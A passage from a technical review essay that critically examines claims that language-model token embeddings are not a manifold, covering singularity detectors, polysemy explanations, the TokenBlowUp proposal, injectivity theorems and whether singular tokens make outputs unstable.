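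The rejected tokens give only mixed support to the idea that rarity explains the rejections. Mistral's list includes a control character and a token for a single raw byte, and all four lists contain obscure fragments. But the lists also contain common words such as "though", "inside" and "kind", and the rare token "SolidGoldMagikarp" is not among GPT-2's rejections. If rare tokens matter, they may do so mainly by affecting the neighbourhoods of other tokens.

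Quemy found that GPT-2's shortest vectors belong mostly to frequent tokens, so a test for frequency effects has to cover both common and rare tokens. One could sort each vocabulary into ten equal groups by frequency and count the rejections in each. If frequency made no difference, every group would have about 20 of the 195 rejections, give or take 4. A group with 35 would clearly suggest that frequency matters. Repeating the count with groups of similar vector length would show whether length explains the pattern. Neither count requires training a new model, though the first needs the training text or a good substitute for it.

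### Other ways to detect a singular point

Counting neighbours can't detect a point where several sheets of equal dimension cross, because the volume there still grows at the normal rate. Two other methods use the arrangement of the neighbours.

In *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales*, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck (2023) examine a ring of neighbours around each point. On an ordinary surface, the points between two radii form one closed loop. At a pinch between two sausages, they form two separate loops. Where a string meets a balloon, they form a loop and a separate piece of string. The method uses persistent homology, which records the connected pieces and holes in a cloud of points and how long each lasts as points farther and farther apart are joined. It compares each ring's record with that of a ring in flat space of the same dimension. The point's score is the average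 difference over many pairs of radii, and a high score means its surroundings don't look flat.

*Hades*, by Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda (2023), checks how a point's neighbours are spread out. It finds the $d$ main directions around the point and projects the neighbours onto the flat space those directions span. Near an ordinary point of a smooth, evenly sampled $d$-dimensional surface, the projected points fill a disc almost uniformly. Where two curves cross, the projected points form an X with empty regions between the arms. The score is a statistical measure of how much the projected points differ from a uniform disc. Lim and colleagues prove that the method finds singular points with high probability where manifolds of equal dimension cross at an angle, which is the case that counting misses.

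Both detectors either take the local dimension as an input or estimate it first, and errors in that estimate affect the score. High dimension also makes detection harder. In eleven dimensions, roughly the regional estimate for GPT-2, the ring around a point encloses a ten-dimensional hole, and the number of points needed to outline such a hole grows exponentially with the dimension. *Hades* doesn't look for holes, but it would still have to measure how uniformly a limited number of tokens fill an eleven-dimensional ball. Uneven density can also raise its score at an ordinary point.

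Language researchers have used ring-like neighbourhoods before. Jakubowski and colleagues, for example, applied a related topological method to their fastText word vectors.

Aamari and Berenfeld (2024), in *A theory of stratification learning*, assume that the points come from a mixture of manifolds with different dimensions, and construct an algorithm that estimates the whole stratified structure. This would suit the hypothesis that numbers, whole words and fragments occupy separate strata, because it would produce an explicit alternative to a single manifold. The neighbour-counting tests produce only rejections, and Robinson and colleagues stress that we can't infer any particular alternative from these. But Aamari and Berenfeld's theory requires points drawn independently from the mixture, and token embeddings are not drawn this way.

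### Controls that could decide the matter

Robinson and colleagues published their tests in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Quemy reran their code in 2026, providing an independent check on the dimension estimates. The rejections need separate checks, and several would be easy to run because the method works on any cloud of points.

The most direct control is to run the same code, with the same windows and limits, on random clouds of the same size. Different clouds would test different explanations:

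- Vectors with the real lengths but random directions keep the clump of short vectors and remove everything else.
- A Gaussian cloud with the same spread and correlations as the real embeddings has a smooth density and no singular points.
- Real embeddings with a little random noise added to each keep the uneven density at larger scales but blur any structure finer than the noise.

If the Gaussian cloud produced about 68 rejections in a vocabulary of GPT-2's size, the published count would not be evidence of irregular structure. If it produced none and the cloud with real lengths produced 68, the short vectors would be the likely cause. If only the noisy copy produced a high count, that would suggest density was the cause, although noise might also leave a large singular structure intact.

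Running the test on random clouds would take little computing time. Nearly all of it goes to computing distances, which for GPT-2 requires about four trillion arithmetic operations, or about a second on a modern graphics card. Twenty random clouds per model would be enough to estimate the rate of false alarms.

Random clouds can't show how many singular points the tests miss. Measuring that would require shapes with singular points at known places, in a realistic number of dimensions and with about 50,000 samples. The published checks used a sphere, a cusp and a lollipop, which are much simpler than a vocabulary. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* describes the same gap in the study of data geometry more generally. Artificial manifolds have known properties but limited relevance, while researchers can measure the geometry of real data only coarsely. Koulakis and Seibold propose a benchmarking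 framework to fill that gap. Although the benchmark doesn't concern token embeddings, smooth benchmark data with a known reach would be a useful test of the limit that Robinson and colleagues chose by eye.

A second kind of control would be to delete a random half of the vocabulary, repeat the tests on the remaining tokens, and compare the results over many such deletions. The tests should usually still detect a strong irregularity, because its remaining neighbours have the same arrangement. A rejection that depends on the exact positions of a few neighbours should appear in some repetitions but not others. Repeating the tests with every embedding scaled to the same length, as Quemy did for the dimension estimates, would show which rejections depend on the lengths.

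Retraining with new random seeds would show which rejections recur and which are accidents of one training run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) provides nine extra training runs for each of the five Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, so this test requires no new training. If two runs each reject 54 of 50,254 tokens at random, the expected number of shared tokens is only 0.06, so even three would be hard to explain by chance. Recurrence alone wouldn't prove that the tokens are singular, because their frequencies are the same in every run and could make the same neighbourhoods look irregular each time. The comparison would also have to include tokens of similar frequency that were not rejected.

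The same caution applies to agreement between detectors. Two unrelated methods that each flag 1% of GPT-2's vocabulary would agree on about five tokens by chance. If neighbour counting and *Hades* agreed on fifty, they would be detecting something real in the embedding table, but it could be a clump rather than a singular point, since uneven density affects both methods. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence of singular points if neither method flagged many points in a smooth cloud with the same density.

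## Do singular points mark words with several meanings?

If some tokens are singular, the main proposed explanation is ambiguity. Jakubowski and colleagues argued in 2020 that a word with several meanings pinches the space of word vectors, because a single vector has to represent all of them.

### How one vector could glue two meanings together

Their example is "mole", which can mean a birthmark or a spy. Similar words should have similar vectors, so "mole" should be close to both "birthmark" and "counterspy", while those two should be far from each other. No arrangement of points can achieve this, because if "mole" is within 0.2 units of both words, they can't be more than 0.4 units apart.

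Jakubowski and colleagues suppose that meanings form a smooth surface, with a separate point for each meaning. The two senses of "mole", the skin blemish and the spy, lie in different regions of this surface. If every meaning had its own word, the word embeddings could keep the surface's shape. But English uses one word for both senses, so an embedding has to give them the same vector. This joins the region of words about skin to the region of words about espionage at a single point. Synonyms don't cause this problem, because two words with the same meaning can have the same vector, or nearly the same.

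Removing the glued point splits its neighbourhood, as at the pinch between two sausages in the first section. The number of pieces equals the number of senses, so "mole" leaves two. (The surface needs at least two dimensions for this to work, since removing any point from a line cuts the line in two.)

The argument assumes that words with similar meanings always get similar vectors, so that words related to each sense of "mole" lie near the glued point. But training could instead put "mole" by itself in the gap between the two regions, leaving "birthmark" in one and "counterspy" in the other. The sheets would then not meet, and there would be no pinch. Ambiguity alone therefore doesn't imply a singular point, and we need evidence about where training puts such words.

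### Counting the pieces around a removed word

Jakubowski and colleagues use the simplest form of persistent homology to estimate the number of pieces. It records only the distances at which separate groups of points merge, and ignores holes.

Suppose an ambiguous word in a two-dimensional space has six neighbours. We remove the word and keep only the direction from it to each neighbour, as a point on a circle of radius 1. Three neighbours lie at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and the other three at 180, 190 and 200 degrees. If we join the closest points first, four joins at a distance of 0.17 produce two groups, which don't merge until the distance reaches 1.97. The large gap between these distances is evidence of two separate pieces.

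Their score, called topological polysemy, applies this idea to real word vectors:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Take the $n$ nearest neighbours of the target word, leaving out the word itself.
3. Replace each neighbour with its direction from the target word.
4. Join the directions in order of distance, and add up half of each joining distance.

The last step halves the sum of the distances at which pieces join, rather than counting the pieces. In the example above, the score is half of $4 \times 0.17 + 1.97$, or about 1.3. If the six neighbours were spread evenly around the circle, all five joins would come at a distance of 1 and the score would be 2.5. The word with two clear groups of neighbours gets the lower score.

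The published scores with 50 neighbours have the same weakness. "Reap", which has two senses in the reference data, scores 26.7, and "house", which has 14, scores 29.0. Connecting 50 neighbours takes 49 joins, so the average joining distance is 1.09 for "reap" and 1.18 for "house". The difference could come from extra gaps between groups of neighbours, or from neighbours being about 9% more spread out in every direction, as they might be in a smooth region of higher dimension.

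### How well the score matches dictionaries

Jakubowski and colleagues trained their fastText vectors on 65 million words of text from SemEval-2010, a public competition in language processing. One of its tasks provides 100 ambiguous words, 50 nouns and 50 verbs, with human judgements of how many senses each word has. The researchers compared their score with these counts, with the number of senses listed in the dictionary database WordNet, and with word frequency.

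| Correlation of the score with | 10 neighbours | 40 neighbours | 50 neighbours | 60 neighbours | 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sense counts (100 words) | −0.001 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.414 | 0.333 |
| WordNet senses (62,049 words) | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Word frequency (127,151 words) | 0.002 | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.008 | −0.013 |

A correlation of 0.424 means the score accounts for about 18% of the variation in human sense counts. With only 100 words, the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.57, and the true correlation may be somewhat lower than 0.424 because 50 neighbours gave the best result of the sizes tested. The score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in WordNet's sense counts with 50 neighbours.

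Jakubowski and colleagues expected a weaker result for WordNet because it distinguishes word meanings very finely and their training text was too small to give good vectors for most words. That could explain a low correlation, but not why the WordNet correlation and the correlation with human counts vary differently with the number of neighbours. The WordNet correlation is highest with 10 neighbours, where the correlation with human counts vanishes. If both reflected the same pinches, they should peak at similar numbers of neighbours.

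The frequency check matters because common words tend to have more senses. The correlations are close to zero, which is reassuring, but they cover the whole vocabulary, while the 0.424 comes from 100 selected words. Jakubowski and colleagues give no separate frequency check for those words. If they used the ordinary linear coefficient, a few extremely common words would dominate it, so the logarithm of frequency would have been better.

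Jakubowski and colleagues also tried the SemEval task itself, in which a program must sort 8,915 passages containing the 100 words into groups by sense. Their program clusters each word's neighbours and assigns each passage to the cluster whose words overlap most with it. They measure success by multiplying two scores, the V-measure, which tends to be higher when there are many groups, and the F-score, which is higher when there are few. Their best version scored 0.074, compared with 0.078 for the strongest system in the original competition. Putting all of a word's passages in one group scores 0, and putting each passage in its own group scores 0.029.

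This is a good result for such a simple program, but it is weak evidence for pinches. The best version didn't use the topological score, and it used 5,000 neighbours, about 4% of the vocabulary, whereas a pinch is a property of a point's immediate surroundings. When a different version used the score to choose the number of clusters for each word, the product rose only from 0.057 to 0.059. The task also provides labels only for the test passages, so the researchers must have chosen their best settings using the test results.

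A later attempt to count senses did no better than guessing. Rawson, Dooley and colleagues (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis for Word Sense Disambiguation*, expected "bank", for example, to connect a cluster of financial words to a cluster of river words, so that removing it would separate them. They trained word2vec vectors on a text with labelled senses and counted the groups that stayed separate for unusually long. The average relative error was 0.41 at best for words with 2 to 9 senses, and 0.19 for words with 10 to 19.

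Rawson and colleagues consider this very good, but they don't compare it with a simple guess. If sense counts were evenly spread within each range, always guessing 4 for the first group would give an error of 0.42, and always guessing 13 for the second would give 0.18. They used 25 neighbours for the first group and 200 for the second, so the best settings depended on roughly how many senses a word had, which is what the method was meant to estimate.

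### Ambiguous tokens in language models

Jakubowski and colleagues expected pinching to be weaker in models that give a word different vectors in different contexts. A language model's embedding table is an intermediate case. It has only one vector for "mole", but later layers can use the context to determine which sense applies, so there is less need for training to place that vector near the words for every sense.

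Robinson and colleagues nevertheless apply the same reading to their irregular tokens. They call several of the tokens that fail the fiber-bundle tests "clear homonyms", and discuss four:

- "affect" (GPT-2) and "monitor" (Mistral 7B) can each be a noun or a verb, with different meanings.
- "wins" (GPT-2) can be a noun or a verb, or the start of "winsome".
- "aunder" (GPT-2) is part of "launder", which one can do to clothes or to money.

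The standard is easy to meet, because many English words can be both nouns and verbs, and a fragment qualifies if it can become an ambiguous word. The full list of 23 also includes "laughable", "nuance", "Thankfully", "Malaysian" and "donor", which have no obvious pair of unrelated meanings.

Robinson and colleagues don't report how many ordinary tokens would qualify, so we can't tell whether four out of 23 is unusually high. The share on their list is 17%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 37%. If a quarter of all tokens met the same standard, we would expect about six among 23 chosen at random, and at least ten would have to qualify for the excess to be significant at the 5% level. A fair count would use raters who didn't know which tokens had failed and compare the failures with other tokens of similar frequency.

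None of the standard examples of ambiguous words in this literature ("bank", "bat", "bow", "chip", "house", "mole", "spring" and "tie") is among the tokens that fail the manifold test in any of the four models. Their absence doesn't refute the explanation, because some may not be single tokens in every vocabulary and the tests probably miss many singular points. But little in the list of failures suggests a connection to ambiguity.

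There is also a mismatch between the theory and the test. Suppose that two flat, two-dimensional sheets with equal density meet at a right angle at "mole", and nowhere else. At "mole" itself the slope stays at 2, as at any such glued point, so "mole" passes. From a word on one sheet at distance $a$ from "mole", the number of neighbours within distance $r$ is proportional to

$$N(r) = \begin{cases} r^2 & \text{for } r \le a, \\ 2r^2 - a^2 & \text{for } r > a, \end{cases}$$

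because the ball reaches the second sheet once $r$ exceeds $a$. The slope jumps from 2 to 4 and then falls back towards 2. The fiber-bundle test should therefore reject the neighbours of an ambiguous word, such as "birthmark", more readily than the ambiguous word itself.

An ambiguous token could fail the test if its sheets had different dimensions. The lower-dimensional sheet would account for most of the count at small radii and the higher-dimensional sheet for most of it at larger radii, so the slope would rise. The sheets for "affect" and "monitor" may differ in this way, but that is an additional assumption, and the argument from gluing gives no reason to expect it.

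### The sum-of-senses account

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had already proposed a different account, in which the vector of an ambiguous word is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words. For a word with two senses that occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times in the training text,

$$v \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\, v_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\, v_2.$$

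They derive this from a simplified model of how text arises. Each stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector, and a word is more likely to occur if its own vector points in a similar direction. Under this model, applying a linear transformation to the average of all the contexts in which a word occurs gives the word's vector, and the transformation is the same for every word. If three-quarters of the occurrences of "mole" are about skin, then three-quarters of its average context comes from texts about skin, and its vector combines its meanings in the same proportions.

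This account doesn't predict a pinch. Suppose the two sense vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, so they are 1.41 units apart. If the senses are equally common, "mole" lies halfway between them, 0.71 units from each. If one sense is three times as common as the other, "mole" lies 0.35 units from the common sense and 1.06 from the rare one. In both cases, the words around each sense stay where they are, and "mole" lies in the gap between the two groups.

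The evidence from Jakubowski and colleagues can't distinguish this arrangement from a pinch. Seen from "mole", the two senses lie in exactly opposite directions, so persistent homology would find two separate groups of neighbours, and clustering the neighbours would recover the senses. The two accounts differ in how close the neighbours come to the word. At a pinch, both sheets continue right up to it, while the sum-of-senses account predicts a gap around it. We would need enough neighbours to tell that gap from ordinary spacing.

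Arora and colleagues tested their account by making words artificially ambiguous. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with a single invented word, and trained a vector for it. For 10 pairs, the average cosine similarity between the trained vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still above 0.7.

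In this version of the experiment, they held the vectors of all the other words fixed. Gluing was therefore impossible, because the neighbours couldn't move with a sense to a shared point. But they also trained every vector from scratch with word2vec, which left the neighbours free to move, and aligned the new space with the old one using the words not involved in any pair. The invented words still ended up roughly where the sum predicts, with similarities between 0.86 and 0.92, which favours a word in the gap over a pinch.

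The second test used real words. Arora and colleagues built a vector for each sense of a word from its WordNet definition and example sentences, then measured the angle between the word's vector and the flat subspace spanned by its sense vectors. The average cosine of this angle was between 0.72 and 0.76 for three kinds of word vector. It would be about 0.1 if the vector of a word with three senses were replaced by a random vector in 300 dimensions.

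The sum-of-senses account can still produce singular points, but they would tend to be the words with the fewest senses. Arora and colleagues found that about 2,000 basic directions, which they call atoms of discourse, are enough to describe a vocabulary, with at most five atoms for each word. For "tie", the atoms correspond to clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, apparently by mistake, opera singers. Taken literally, this puts the words on a huge collection of five-dimensional flat pieces, one for each choice of five atoms. A word that uses five atoms lies inside a single piece, where the shape is smooth, but a word that uses only one lies on every piece that includes that atom, so it is a singular point where many pieces cross.

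All of this evidence comes from older word vectors, but the test with invented words would also work on a small language model. One could merge pairs of unrelated tokens in the training text, retrain the model, and check whether the neighbours of the two original tokens had moved towards each other. Rawson and colleagues proposed the reverse experiment, which replaces an ambiguous word with a different invented word for each sense, but they didn't carry it out.

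### Replacing a point with its directions

In *TokenBlowUp*, Zhao (2025) takes it as established that ambiguity causes singular points and proposes removing them with a blow-up, a standard tool of algebraic geometry that replaces a point with the set of all lines through it. Zhao withdrew the preprint on 30 October 2025.

For two lines that cross at right angles in a plane, the blow-up records the direction from the crossing to each point. This direction is 0 degrees for points on the horizontal line and 90 degrees for points on the vertical line. The crossing has no direction, so the blow-up replaces it with one copy for each possible direction. The horizontal line now passes through the 0-degree copy and the vertical line through the 90-degree copy, so the lines no longer meet. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional latent space, the directions through a point form a 767-dimensional space.

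Zhao would give each meaning of a singular token its own direction. Ordinary tokens would keep their vectors. For a singular token, a small neural network would select a direction based on the tokens on either side, so "bank" next to "river" would get a different direction from "bank" next to "computers".

Zhao calls a token singular if its estimated dimension differs by more than a threshold $\epsilon$ between any two radii up to a limit $r_{\max}$. The main theorem states that after the blow-up, the estimated dimension varies by less than $\epsilon$ at every new point. But the proof assumes most of what it needs to show. It assumes that the neighbourhood of a singular token is a mixture of clusters, one per meaning, each with its own dimension, and then asserts that each new point has only one of these clusters around it. That could hold at very small radii, but the theorem covers all radii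 up to $r_{\max}$. The proof also ignores directions that contain no cluster, and it doesn't say how to measure distances in the new space, which is needed to estimate dimension at the new points.

The definition is also too broad, because it would count a point on the smooth strip of tape from the first section as singular. And the method fails if the sum-of-senses account is right. If a word's vector is a weighted sum of two senses, the senses lie in exactly opposite directions from that vector, whatever the weights. A blow-up records lines, so it treats opposite directions as the same and would assign both senses to the same new point.

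Zhao writes that singularities often correspond to words with several meanings and cites Robinson and colleagues, but their four examples don't establish this. Zhao describes the work as purely theoretical, and it doesn't compute the singular tokens of any model or train a network to choose directions. Ordinary language models already use attention to adjust a token's vector to its context, so an experiment would have to show that choosing a direction first improves on that.

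## Do singular points make a model's output unstable?

In their abstract, Robinson and colleagues predict that when two prompts have the same meaning but only one contains an irregular token, the response to that prompt will be less stable. This prediction combines two claims: that singular points in the token subspace persist through the model's layers into its output, and that they make the output unstable, so that small changes to a prompt cause large changes in the answer. A theorem supports the first claim, under conditions that are hard to check, but the second doesn't follow from it.

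### When the shape of the input survives

Theorem 2 of Robinson and colleagues compares how many numbers it takes to describe a model's input and its output. Suppose that the token subspace lies inside a smooth manifold of dimension $d$, that the model reads $w$ tokens of context, and that its latent space has $\ell$ dimensions. Someone then collects $m$ tokens of output. If

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w,$$

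a "generic" transformer maps the space of all input sequences into the space of outputs without changing its topology. Different sequences give different outputs, and the map neither tears the space nor glues parts of it together. A pinch in the input is therefore still a pinch in the output.

The factor of 2 comes from how self-crossings depend on dimension. A curve drawn in a plane often crosses itself, and shifting it slightly doesn't remove the crossing, but in three dimensions a slight shift can separate the two strands. In general, a typical map of a $k$-dimensional shape avoids self-crossings if the target has more than $2k$ dimensions. Sequences of $w$ tokens fill a space of dimension $wd$, and $m$ output vectors contain $m\ell$ numbers, so the theorem requires $m\ell$ to be greater than $2wd$.

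For Mistral 7B, Robinson and colleagues take $d = 48$, the median dimension at the smaller radius. Both $w$ and $\ell$ are 4,096, so $2wd/\ell$ is 96, and 97 output tokens are enough. For GPT-2, with $d = 389$, the same calculation gives 1,038 tokens, but the context holds only 1,024.

| Model | Context length | $d$, smaller radius | Output tokens needed | $d$, larger radius | Output tokens needed |
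|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,024 | 389 | 1,038 | 14 | 38 |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 | 11 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 48 | 97 | 6 | 13 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 108 | 217 | 5 | 11 |

The context length hardly matters, because one can always collect as many output tokens as the context holds. A suitable $m$ therefore exists whenever $2d$ is less than $\ell$. GPT-2 narrowly misses this condition at the smaller radius, since $2d$ is 778 and $\ell$ is 768.

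A median is the wrong value to use for $d$, though, because the containing manifold has to hold every token and can't have fewer dimensions than any part of the shape inside it. A quarter of Mistral's tokens have estimates of 220 or more. With $d = 220$, the theorem requires 441 output tokens, which is still far below 4,096. The condition would fail for Mistral only if $d$ had to be 2,048 or more, so Mistral probably still meets it, but the published quartiles don't include the maximum estimate.

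Singular points can raise $d$ further. Three wires that run along the edges of a room and meet in a corner form a one-dimensional shape, but no smooth surface contains all three, because its tangent plane at the corner would have to include three independent directions. A manifold that contains them must have at least three dimensions, and more if more pieces meet at one point.

The larger-radius figures, with which all four models pass, are even less suitable than the medians at the smaller radius. On a fiber bundle, they measure only the base, but the containing manifold must also hold the fibers. The smaller-radius figures, however, may be far too high. Quemy found a median of 41 after excluding the shortest vectors, and with that median GPT-2 would need only 110 output tokens.

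### What the theorem counts as output

In Theorem 2, an output token is a vector of $\ell$ numbers, not a word. In text from Mistral, 97 tokens are 97 choices from a list of 32,016, so they can't show a continuous shape. Observing one would require the model's internal vectors or its probabilities for the next token.

The theorem also simplifies how a model generates text. It relies on a result from *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025), in which each output vector is fed directly back into the context as the next input. A real language model draws a token at random from its predicted probabilities and adds that token's embedding to the context. This draw breaks the continuity that the proof needs. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn token the same, which erases the change, but occasionally it produces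 a different token, which magnifies the change.

The underlying result is narrower and avoids the problem. In it, the earlier tokens are fixed and only the last one varies. It requires that $2d < m\ell$, and a single output vector is enough for Mistral, because 96 is less than 4,096. With only one output vector, no output goes back into the context, so the random draw doesn't matter. To cover whole sequences, Robinson and colleagues replace $d$ with $wd$ and call the extension easy, but they don't write out a proof. The one-token version is enough to ask whether the shape around "ember" is preserved.

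### Is a trained transformer generic?

Here, "generic" means that the theorem holds for a residual subset of the smooth functions that turn a context into an output vector. A residual subset is the intersection of countably many open, dense sets. Any smooth function can therefore be approximated as closely as we like by one for which the theorem holds.

Robinson and colleagues' proof concerns generic smooth functions, although they refer to a generic set of transformers. Transformers with a given architecture are a tiny part of the space of all smooth functions, and they could all be exceptions to the result. For example, a model that scaled every embedding to length 1 before doing anything else would give the same output for a vector and its double, whatever its weights were, while nearly every smooth function gives different outputs for the two. Someone would have to show separately that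 trained transformers behave like generic smooth functions.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer (the GPT type) gives every prompt a different hidden state at its last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

Their proof compares two prompts $s$ and $s'$ through

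$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights and $r$ is the last hidden state. The two prompts collide when $h(\theta) = 0$. For common activation functions, $h$ is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random choice of weights has no chance of hitting. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by making an attention head look at the first position where the prompts differ. They then show that any finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, keeps the probability of a collision at zero.

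The theorem covers plain and mini-batch gradient descent, whereas developers train most language models with Adam, which uses a different update rule. But Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons across six trained models and found no collisions. The smallest distances between hidden states were far above their threshold for a collision, one millionth. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding.

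This doesn't show that singular points survive the map. The prompts form a finite set, and an injective map can send any finite set to points on a straight line, leaving no trace of a pinch. For a pinch to survive, the map also has to be injective on the continuous shape between the tokens, and the proof doesn't extend to that case in an obvious way. For each pair of prompts, the proof excludes a set of weights with measure zero, and the union of finitely many such sets still has measure zero. But a continuous shape has uncountably many pairs of points, so the excluded sets could together cover every possible choice of weights.

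*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that attention, normalisation and other standard components are not injective when the input can be any list of vectors, so an input constructed to reproduce a given output need not resemble the original input. The token subspace is larger than the finite list of tokens but much smaller than the latent space, and nobody has proved that trained transformers are injective on it.

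### Can a longer context remove a singular point?

An earlier draft by Robinson and colleagues argued that adding context does not always remove singular points. It used the lemma that if $X$ and $X \times Y$ are both manifolds, then $Y$ is a manifold too, where $X \times Y$ is the space of all pairs with one point from each. If $T$ is the token subspace, the sequences of $w$ tokens form the product $T^w = T^{w-1} \times T$. So if $T$ is not a manifold but $T^{w-1}$ is, then $T^w$ can't be one. At best, every other context length would be free of singular points.

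The lemma is false. In the 1950s, the topologist R. H. Bing constructed a counterexample, the dogbone space, by collapsing a family of arcs in ordinary three-dimensional space to points. The dogbone space is not a manifold, but its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The draft's proof called the projection from $X \times Y$ to $Y$ a submersion. That term applies only to smooth maps between manifolds, so the proof assumed what it was supposed to show. The final version omits the lemma from its main text.

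The counterexample doesn't rescue the hope, however, because ordinary pinches and changes of dimension do survive. To see why, take a thin shell around a point, count its separate pieces, subtract one, and add the number of holes of every dimension. On a surface, the shell around an ordinary point is a circle, with one piece and one hole, so the score is 1. Other points compare as follows:

- Where two sausages meet at a pinch, the shell is two circles. It has two pieces and two holes, so the score is 3.
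- Where a string meets a balloon, the shell is a circle and a separate point, and the score is 2.
- At the edge of a sheet, the shell is an arc, and the score is 0.

A sequence's score is the product of its tokens' scores, by the Künneth formula, a standard result in topology. One pinched token among nine ordinary ones gives a score of 3, and two among eight give 9. Points in a manifold score 1 in the interior and 0 on the boundary, so these sequences remain singular at any context length. The lemma can fail only for singular points with a score of 1, such as those in the dogbone space, and nobody has suggested that token embeddings contain such points.

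The tip of a thorn also has a score of 1, since it is singular only if we require smoothness. Its singularity persists in the space of sequences for a different reason. Replacing all but one token in a sequence with fixed tokens is a smooth operation, and doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. By a standard theorem, if the space of sequences were a smooth surface, the result of such an operation would be smooth too. But the result is a copy of the token subspace, including the tip of the thorn, so the space of sequences can't be smooth at any context length.

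So the draft's conclusion was right for the singular points that matter here, even though its lemma was wrong. But the conclusion applies to lists of embeddings before the model has processed them. Attention can still use context to clarify what a word means, whatever the token subspace looks like.

### Recovering dimension from a model's answers

If the token subspace survives into the output, it should be measurable there. In their structured-prompt study, Robinson, Dey and Kushner tried this with Llemma 7B, whose public embedding table can be used to check the result. For each token, they cleared the context, sent a fixed prefix followed by that token, and recorded the response. They repeated the query to estimate the probability of each output token, then used these estimates as new coordinates for the input token.

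Robinson and colleagues compared three ways to choose the coordinates:

1. The three highest probabilities at each of 30 output positions, without recording which tokens they belonged to. This gives 90 numbers.
2. The probability of each of the 32,016 tokens, combined over a response of 30 tokens.
3. The probability of each of the 32,016 tokens as the first token of the response.

They assumed that every part of the token subspace has dimension 14 or less and doubled this bound to get the dimension of a containing manifold, $d = 28$. They then needed more than 56 coordinates, which even the first method provides. Collecting the responses for the whole vocabulary took 13 hours on a laptop, and estimating the dimensions by counting neighbours took another 3.

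The comparison of all three methods used only 200 tokens because the second and third methods produce so many coordinates. Half were a random sample of the vocabulary, and half came from tokens known to have a dimension below 5. All three methods gave lower dimensions for the low-dimensional group, though the estimates were biased and more scattered than those from the embedding table. When the first method was applied to every token, the distribution of dimensions was close to that of the larger-radius estimates from the embeddings.

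This match is some evidence that a token's surroundings affect the model's answers, but noise could explain part of it. Robinson and colleagues report that noise biases the estimates towards about 10, which is close to the typical larger-radius dimension in Llemma. A method that returned about 10 for every token would therefore also reproduce the centre of the distribution. The lower values for the low-dimensional group are better evidence, but they could have another cause. Some of those tokens may be rare ones that the model barely learned, which could produce similar odd responses and so lie close together in the new coordinates.

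The study also provides no evidence that singular points survive. A map that preserves topology preserves dimension at every scale, but the dimension at smaller radii, which is much higher in Llemma, did not appear in the outputs. Robinson and colleagues interpret this missing dimension as noise that the model mostly ignores. It could equally be an artefact of short vectors in the embedding table, or sampling error may have hidden it in the outputs. The curves from the outputs also had no clear corners, so the researchers assigned each token only one dimension. That left no changes of slope to compare with those at the irregular tokens in the embedding table.

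Because Llemma's weights are public, a better version could replace the repeated queries with one pass through the model, which gives the exact probability of every possible first token. This would remove the sampling error from the third method. One could then run the tests for irregular tokens on both sets of coordinates and see whether the same tokens fail.

### Why a singular point need not cause instability

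Even if every singular point survived, the output could be perfectly stable. Take a cone and the identity map, which leaves every point where it is. The tip of the cone is singular in the input and singular in the output. But if we move the input by 0.01 units, the output also moves by exactly 0.01 units, at the tip as everywhere else. The usual measure of a map's sensitivity is the ratio

$$\frac{|f(x) - f(y)|}{|x - y|}$$

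for nearby points $x$ and $y$, and for the identity map this is always 1. The map $f(x) = 1000x$ on a straight line has a ratio of 1,000, although a line has no singular points at all. Sensitivity is a property of the map, and the shape of the input doesn't determine it.

Theorem 2 suggests the opposite. A map that preserves topology is continuous, so inputs that are close enough together give outputs that are close together, including at singular points. Robinson and colleagues also conclude in the structured-prompt study that tokens near each other produce similar responses. The theorem doesn't rule out instability, because it doesn't limit the ratio of output change to input change, but it gives no reason to expect more instability near a singular point.

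In Mistral, Llemma and Pythia, which have separate input embeddings, the neighbours that make a token irregular also don't directly affect the model's output unless they appear in the context. If we moved all the neighbours of "ember" to the far side of Mistral's latent space, the test would give a different result for "ember", but the next-token probabilities would be exactly the same for any prompt without those neighbours. (GPT-2 uses a single matrix for input and output, so moving embeddings would also change its output scores.) An irregular neighbourhood can therefore be at most a symptom of something in training that also affected the later layers.

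A user also cannot move a token's embedding continuously. Replacing "donor" with "sponsor" switches from one embedding to another, so the map's behaviour at arbitrarily small distances does not affect the result. Embeddings can move slightly in other ways, such as when engineers store them at lower precision or researchers add noise to them, but the effect then depends on how steep the map is at each embedding.

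Robinson and colleagues also expect irregular tokens to give highly variable outputs when someone repeats a query. An identical query has identical embeddings, so the model computes the same probabilities each time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. The answers vary because the model draws tokens at random according to these probabilities. If the two most likely first tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two runs begin with the same token 82% of the time, compared with 50% if both probabilities are 0.5. Irregular tokens might lead to more even probabilities, but the shape of a token's neighbourhood doesn't imply this, so it would have to be shown empirically.

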